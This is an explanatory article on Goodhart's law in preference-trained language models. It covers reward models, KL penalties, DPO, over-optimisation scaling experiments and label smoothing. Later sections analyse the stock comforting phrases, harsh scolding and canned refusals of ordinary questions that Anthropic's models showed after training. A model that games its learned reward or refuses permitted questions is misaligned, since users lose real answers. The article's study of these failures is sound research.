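# Goodhart's law in preference-trained language models: stock phrases from over-training, and what label smoothing and ensembling do about them

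## How preference training works and what Goodhart's law says about it

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI established the standard procedure with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous.

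The scores are an imperfect proxy for quality. Goodhart's law is the observation that such proxies tend to fail when they are optimised hard. In a language model, this failure often makes responses sound alike. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists the common signs in early chat models: phrases such as "As an AI language model..." and "Certainly!...", along with hedging, repetition and too many apologies. Boilerplate is stock wording that appears across many prompts, whether or not it fits. Lambert considers it an open question which training errors produce these habits.

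In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often check the answer. Most language tasks have no such check, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, so developers have to learn the reward from data.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference training starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. The developers collect prompts, have this model write two responses, A and B, to each, and ask a labeller which is better. They record the answer as a preference label, which is 1 if the labeller prefers A, 0 if the labeller prefers B, or a probability in between.

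Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model. The two are the same thing.)

The labels contain only comparisons, while the reward model has to output scores. The Bradley-Terry model connects them. It assumes that each response has some underlying strength and that a labeller's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

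P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probability P fits the label y:

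loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction to the scores. If A is labelled the winner with a label of exactly 1, the loss falls to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss on that pair, even if the labeller only slightly preferred A.

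### Training the policy

The language model under training is the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty. The policy is to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

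The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of log(policy's probability / starting model's probability), so it grows quickly when the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely have written. The weight λ sets how heavily this movement is penalised, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used the penalty in 2026.

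This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, take the probability that the starting model gave to each response, multiply it by exp(r/λ), and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/λ) / Z

Z is the rescaling sum. Writing the KL divergence as an average log-ratio and dividing the whole objective by −λ gives the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above, minus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when its two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution, which real training only approximates.

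In an invented example of how the formula works, a prompt has three possible responses: an ordinary one that scores 0, a good one that scores 1, and a rare one, perhaps a line of stock reassurance, that scores 3.

| | Ordinary (score 0) | Good (score 1) | Rare (score 3) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 |
| λ = 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 |
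| λ = 0.25 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 2.97 |

Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from the ordinary response to the good one, while strong optimisation moves almost all of it to the response with the top score, even if the starting model wrote that response only once in a hundred tries. The formula depends on r and λ only through the ratio r/λ, so halving λ has the same effect as doubling every score. A reward model that exaggerates the differences between scores therefore makes the optimisation stronger, even if λ stays the same.

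Best-of-n sampling is an alternative to reinforcement learning for optimising against a reward model. The starting model writes n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses that users see. The KL divergence of that distribution from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000 (in natural-log units). Because the divergence grows slowly, best-of-n is a gentle optimiser for the compute it uses. It is also convenient for experiments, because researchers can adjust the optimisation pressure by changing n.

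Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Solving the exact solution above for the score gives r = λ × log(new probability / starting probability) + λ log Z. Both responses to a prompt share the same Z, so it cancels out of r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry probability then depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the starting model, so developers can put that expression into the cross-entropy loss and train the policy on the labels. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with most weight on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Developers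 of many open models then adopted it.

DPO still has the underlying problem, because the policy's implicit score comes from the same labels. Lambert considers DPO and its relatives prone to over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher learned score still means better responses. He also reports that in practice the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response often fall, with the rejected one's falling faster. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

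### AI feedback

A language model can replace the labeller, which developers call AI feedback. The judge model receives the prompt, two responses marked (A) and (B), and often a written principle for comparing them. Earlier systems picked the response whose letter the judge gave the higher probability as its next word. Newer judges usually write out their reasoning before choosing. The rest of the pipeline is unchanged. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, drew its principles from a written list and led to wide use of the technique.

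AI labels are appealing largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human labels as high-noise and low-bias, and AI labels as low-noise and high-bias. This difference matters a lot for Goodhart's law. If a tired labeller picks the worse response by accident, other labels on similar pairs will tend to outweigh the mistake. But if a judge model has a small, consistent bias toward a certain tone, that bias affects every label, and collecting more labels only trains the reward model to reproduce it more precisely.

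### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

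Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They call what someone wants the goal and what that person can measure the proxy. In preference training, the goal is response quality and the proxy is the learned score.

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
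- **Extremal:** selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** proxy and goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

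These kinds often occur together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied the scheme to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and gave an example of the causal kind. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good. A reward model can then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy makes its answers longer without making them more informative. The adversarial kind would require a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for that. The regressional and extremal kinds bear most directly on softer labels and ensembles.

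**Regressional Goodhart** is a matter of luck. Pick the response with the highest score out of a hundred, and it probably owes its place partly to real quality and partly to an error in its favour. Gao and colleagues put numbers on this. If quality and error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and both average zero, then

expected quality of a response with score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

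When the error and quality have equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the error's variance is a third of quality's, the expected quality is 3. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since every inexact measure produces it. It is also fairly mild, because expected quality still rises with the score, so the highest-scoring response still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly.

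So regressional Goodhart with well-behaved errors cannot explain answers that get worse as training continues. Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in October 2022, with true quality first rising and then falling as the learned score climbed. Either the errors break the formula's assumptions or some other mechanism is at work. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, which long tails favour and under which further optimisation does harm.

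**Extremal Goodhart** is the other possibility, and Gao and colleagues expected it to be the main cause of the decline. A reward model learns from the responses in its training comparisons. Optimisation then changes the policy's responses until they no longer resemble those comparisons, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. *Embedded Agency* relates the two kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it comes with a sharp change in behaviour.

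Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal kind into two. In the first, the learned relationship was always too simple, but it worked well enough on ordinary cases that nobody noticed. A straight line, for example, can fit a short stretch of a curve well and miss badly further out. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when wind-speed instruments read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. Answer length can illustrate the first kind. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons. The reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

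The three-response example shows the same rise and fall in true quality. Suppose the scores of the ordinary and good responses are correct, but the rare response hardly ever appeared in the training comparisons, and its learned score is 3 when its true value is −1. Average true quality starts at 0.38 and rises to 0.46 at λ = 1, because the good response gains more probability than the rare one. It then falls to −0.15 at λ = 0.5 and −0.97 at λ = 0.25. Over the same range the average learned score climbs from 0.42 to 2.97, so a developer who watched only that score would think training was going well.

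Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, so testing it on held-out examples exposes the problem. An over-optimised policy, as Lambert explains, does earn a higher learned score on new prompts as well as old ones. The score itself is flawed, so detecting the problem requires a different measure of quality.

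Labels are an imperfect source for that different measure. Gao and colleagues point to a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which their experiments could not capture. In their example, taken from earlier robotics research, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the people judging it approved. A reward model that reproduced those judgements perfectly would also have scored the hand highly.

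## October 2022: measuring what happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022, but nobody had measured it carefully, because measuring it was expensive. Two versions of a policy often differ only slightly in quality, so detecting the difference takes many human comparisons, and plotting a curve takes that many at every point. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the expense by using a model in place of the human raters.

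### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train a series of smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model was a proxy for the gold model, as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and scored its responses with the gold model throughout.

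The gold model gave hard labels. Whichever response had the higher gold score received a 1, however narrow the margin. This discarded the gold model's confidence and left the proxies miscalibrated, so Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards with the help of soft labels. (They also tried drawing each label at random, but the results were noisier.)

The policies came from the GPT-3 family, and most had 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Some experiments used best-of-n sampling, and others used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, mostly with no KL penalty. The researchers set the starting policy's average score to 0 and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

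One prompt in the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a learned score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold reward recovered to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, so the pattern is visible only in averages over many prompts.

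### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the learned score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted both against d = √KL. For small changes, a policy that has moved twice as far has about four times the KL divergence, so the square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

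reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β sets how quickly the gains run out. Their values differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, so testing them on new data matters more than usual. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results accurately up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

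Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, and let the learned score rise by 1.2 for each unit of d:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Samples needed (n) | Learned score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
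| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer should stop at about 150 samples. Drawing 22,000 gives responses no better than the best of 6.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β log d. The reward peaks where this slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its value there is βd. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gold reward of 0.90. The reward falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β) ≈ 12.2, a KL divergence of about 148.

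In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the last step produced, so the same KL divergence means a different amount of optimisation for each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the learned score rather than KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

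### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. With the policy and the training data fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so the whole benefit came from the lower β. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small reduction has a large effect. In the example above, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the gold reward at the peak from 0.90 to 1.55.

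More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for the shortage. Random guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

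Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one four years later. They showed that, in a simplified model with bell-curve rewards, the best achievable gain grows like

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm comes from a familiar fact about luck: the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only like √(log n). M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, so they can only identify the best of that many. In this model, a hundred times more data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by about a quarter. The formula also gives a rule for setting the KL budget, which should grow with log M. A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks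 over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for the square root. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. However, they reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

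Developers can also collect labels in rounds, retraining the reward model each time on responses from the current policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If reinforcement learning covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same throughout, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. The total is βd log k higher than with a single round, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

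Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between learned score and gold reward was also nearly the same.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against over-optimisation, did surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several values of the penalty coefficient λ and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger λ made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but stopping the training early could do the same. At any given distance, the penalised runs had higher learned scores but no more gold reward. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

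Early stopping is useful if the developer stops at the right point, but limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model doesn't correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the policy still maximises the same faulty score within a smaller region. Distance is also a crude guide to where the score is reliable. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a KL penalty kept the gold reward rising only while the policy stayed close to the starting model. A method that estimated which responses the reward model could score reliably let the policy move further without a decline in gold reward.

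By 2026, some developers had dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a rule can check the answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping it is riskier when the score comes from a learned reward model or an AI judge. Their alternative, gradient regularization, discourages the policy from settling on sharp peaks in the score, where a small change in the response would change the score a lot, because such peaks are often errors. It beat the KL penalty in their tests. They do not show that it helps where the score is wrong over a broad, flat region, as it may be when a certain tone earns a steady bonus.

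### Why the gold reward falls

Regressional Goodhart explains part of the gap between the learned score and the gold reward. If the errors are well-behaved, it makes the expected gold reward a fixed fraction of the learned score. The learned score in the experiments rose roughly in proportion to d, so this mechanism alone would make the gold reward rise in proportion to d too, but more slowly.

Gao and colleagues therefore matched lucky errors to the α term. In the best-of-n table, the learned score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance and α is 1, so lucky errors account for a loss of 0.2 per unit. At d = 4, the learned score is 4.8 and the gold reward is 0. Lucky errors account for 0.8 of that gap, and the β term accounts for the remaining 4.0. Gao and colleagues attributed the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. On that reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they score unfamiliar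 responses more accurately.

The argument assumes that errors are well-behaved and independent of quality, which may not be true. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if independent errors have light tails, so that huge errors are extremely rare, true quality keeps rising as λ shrinks. If their tails are heavy, a sufficiently high score almost always comes from a huge error, so the average quality of responses above a score threshold falls back to the starting level as the threshold rises.

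The KL penalty offers no protection in the heavy-tailed case. Suppose the policy produces responses with errors larger than t with probability c/t. These responses add at least about c to its average score, however large t is. As t grows, their probability falls and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A policy can therefore get a very high score while staying almost identical to the starting model.

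Heavy tails probably don't explain the 2022 curves, though. Independent heavy-tailed errors would bring quality back to its starting level, but the fitted curves fall below it. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They thought the independence assumption was more likely to fail in practice. If a reward model overrates certain kinds of response, optimisation steers the policy towards them, as in the extremal explanation.

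### How a small bonus becomes boilerplate

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective helps explain why an over-optimised policy tends to repeat itself across prompts, though it could in principle go wrong in a different way on each one. In the 2022 experiments, a larger λ had much the same effect as stopping earlier, so the solution is also a rough guide to runs without a penalty.

Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of the starting model's responses, and the reward model gives any response that contains it 1 extra unit of reward, all else equal. Since the solution weights each response by exp(r/λ), responses with the phrase gain an extra factor of exp(1/λ) over the others, and the share of responses that contain it becomes

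0.02 × exp(1/λ) / (0.02 × exp(1/λ) + 0.98)

| λ | Extra factor exp(1/λ) | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

A bonus of 1 is a fairly mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means a response with the phrase beats an otherwise equal response without it 73% of the time. Even a bonus of 0.4, a 60% win rate, would put the phrase in 53% of responses at λ = 0.1.

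The KL penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty for overusing a common phrase is smaller than the reward gained. A policy that used the phrase in every response but otherwise stayed the same would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.02), or about 3.9. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.39, while the average reward rises by 0.98.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws a more general conclusion from the same solution. When the penalty is weak, the policy that maximizes the objective concentrates on a narrow set of high-reward responses, so a better training algorithm will not restore the variety. The solution also preserves the starting model's ratio between phrases that earn the same bonus. If one was originally twenty times as common as the other, it stays twenty times as common after training,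 even when the two together have crowded out everything else. The paper's remedy is to change the rewards so that the solution spreads probability over all the good responses.

All of this can happen even if the bonus is not a mistake, since the phrase may make each response slightly better on its own. A reward model scores one response at a time, so its score cannot reflect how often the user has already read the phrase. The damage is worse if the phrase helped on some training prompts and the reward model then rewards it on all of them. Two months after the scaling experiments, Anthropic described stock phrases of this kind in models it had trained on a written constitution.

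### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the 2022 results would carry over. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of λ, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

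With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately, while the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

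Model size mattered more here than policy size had in 2022. That makes sense, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models had held up better in the earlier experiments. Excess length was only partly to blame, since the decline remained when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length.

They trace the problem to how little the labels constrain the model. The DPO loss depends only on responses that appear in the data, so the model can move probability to other responses without increasing the loss. For example, there might be three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them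 minimizes the loss, but so does one that puts nearly all of it on C, which no labeller has seen, and splits the rest evenly.

The usual training statistics do not show the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO model ranked response pairs and how good its own responses were. In a single experiment on dialogue data in *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving after its win rate had peaked and begun to fall. In a comparable reinforcement learning run, the learned score and the win rate both rose throughout, but that run may have ended before any peak, and DPO had the higher win rates at small distances.

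Several researchers have tried to prevent the decline by changing DPO itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adds importance sampling to DPO, and this version avoided the decline in summarisation tests with a weak penalty. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for their method, PEPO, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO splits the labels into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then combines the policies by giving each response roughly the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. A response that only one policy favours, perhaps because of a quirk in that policy's share of the data, becomes unlikely.

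Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, PEPO comes close to any policy whose typical responses the data cover well. For ordinary DPO, the known guarantees require the data to cover the responses of every possible policy. The proof treats each prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the amount of data required grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for a language model, so the case for using PEPO in practice depends on experiments.

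In those experiments, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss did not select the best DPO model. PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady with two or three policies in the ensemble. Adding more policies made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy then had fewer labels to learn from.

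## December 2022: stock phrases in models trained on a written constitution

Two months after Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation as a falling curve, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described what it looks like in a chatbot's replies. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful text. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply it. When training went on too long, the assistant scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

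### From a prompt to a reward

Reinforcement learning started from an assistant that already avoided most harmful answers. To build it, the researchers had a helpful model answer hostile prompts, criticise each answer in the light of a principle and rewrite it, four times per prompt. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. From there the procedure follows RLHF, except that a language model does the labelling where harm is concerned:

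1. The assistant receives a red-team prompt, meaning one intended to provoke a harmful reply, and writes two responses.
2. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle, which the researchers draw at random from a list of sixteen. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
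3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to each option and rescale them to sum to 1. If it gives (A) 0.30 and (B) 0.10, the preference label is 0.75.
4. They train a reward model on these labels, together with human labels for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

In a second version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. It then put nearly all its probability on one option, so the researchers clamped those labels to between 40 and 60 percent.

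The main models had 52 billion parameters. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, one for each red-team prompt, and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, so AI labels made up about 57% of the total. People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts and a language model generated the rest. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added almost a million more generated prompts, for a total of about 674,000 red-team prompts and 610,000 requests for help. Human judgement about harm entered this stage only through the sixteen principles and a few worked examples shown to the feedback model.

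### What over-training produced

Bai and colleagues report that over-trained models gave some replies to harmful prompts that were too harsh, and could add boilerplate to their replies to most red-team prompts. They describe this as Goodharting and connect it to the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

One of their examples is a reply to the question "Are white people superior to other races?" It has six sentences:

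| Sentence | Content | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the idea as false and harmful | Answers the question |
| 2 | States that all humans are equal and that racism causes suffering | Supports the answer |
| 3 | Tells the user that it is "totally normal to wonder" | Reassurance, loosely tied to the topic |
| 4 | States again that people of every race deserve respect | Repeats the answer |
| 5 | "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." | Stock |
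| 6 | Offers to listen if the user wants to talk | Stock |

The answer is complete after two sentences. Sentences 5 and 6 could follow almost any sensitive question, and so could sentence 3 with small changes. These three sentences make up more than two-fifths of the words. They also treat the user as distressed, although the question gives no sign of it. The reply contains close variants of "valid, valued, and cared for" but not the phrase itself, so a search for the exact wording would miss replies like this one.

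A reply in the paper's appendix shows both symptoms. Asked "Can you trust Asians?", the assistant calls the implied stereotypes "incredibly offensive", urges the user to learn about the harms of racism and suggests therapy. It also encourages the user to become an equal opportunity employer, although the conversation hadn't mentioned employment, and ends with "I'm here to support you." The researchers present this reply as a sample from their main model and don't suggest that it came from an over-trained run.

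The appendix prints six such replies to sensitive questions, and "I'm here to support you" appears in three. One of those three is to a user whose husband hits them, and another is to a child whose teacher is abusing them. An offer of support suits both, but the same words also appear where they don't fit.

### Why one phrase wins on so many prompts

Bai and colleagues do not analyse why the phrases spread, but their labelling procedure suggests an explanation. Five of the sixteen principles favour a polite, friendly or cordial reply. If two responses reject racism equally clearly and one adds a kind closing sentence, that sentence can decide the choice under any of these five. Most of the other principles favour the less harmful or more ethical response. Under those, a kind sentence is unlikely to count against a response and may help it a little.

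None of the principles requires every sentence to be relevant, and the feedback model, like a reward model, cannot take repetition across prompts into account. A comforting phrase therefore slightly helps a response on many red-team prompts and hardly hurts it on any. The reward model can learn to give such phrases a consistent bonus, and strong optimisation amplifies bonuses of this kind.

The phrases were probably not rare even before reinforcement learning began, because the assistant had already been trained on comforting language. One of the sixteen principles for rewriting answers was to write "what a thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist would say". The researchers drew one principle for each of the four rewrites, so they would have used this one at least once for about 23% of the prompts.

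Harshness could spread in a similar way. If a principle asks for the more ethical response, a clear condemnation will usually beat a vague one. The reward model learns to score condemnation highly, but comparisons between fairly ordinary replies contain little information about how much condemnation is too much. This would be a case of extremal Goodhart, because the policy ends up producing replies harsher than those in the comparisons.

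### Canned refusals under human labels

Anthropic had seen formulaic replies before it used AI labels for harm. Assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness often refused to discuss sensitive topics. When asked about the best career path for a woman, one replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this".

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022) traced the problem to Anthropic's instructions to raters. The raters tried to provoke harmful replies, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two responses. This worked well for finding weaknesses, but it taught the models only what to avoid. A reply such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so it scores very well, and a model can learn to give it just by recognising sensitive prompts. The researchers had hoped the models would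 act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. The labels gave the models little chance to learn this beyond the first turn of a conversation.

The researchers' measurements supported this diagnosis. After training, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples. Its helpfulness scores were well within the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

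Bai and colleagues added that raters had favoured the less harmful response, with no penalty for evasion. For their comparison tests, they told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the older assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Its reward model still reflected the old labels, which rewarded evasion. Here the error was in the labels, as it was for the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

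The constitution-trained models were "virtually never evasive". Their new habit of adding comforting phrases to answers was less of a nuisance to users than canned refusals, which replace the answer. Both habits arise because a model can earn a good score on many different prompts with wording that depends very little on the prompt.

AI labels cannot be the only source of the comforting style. The April paper also describes policies, trained on labels from human raters, that recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

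### An observation without a count

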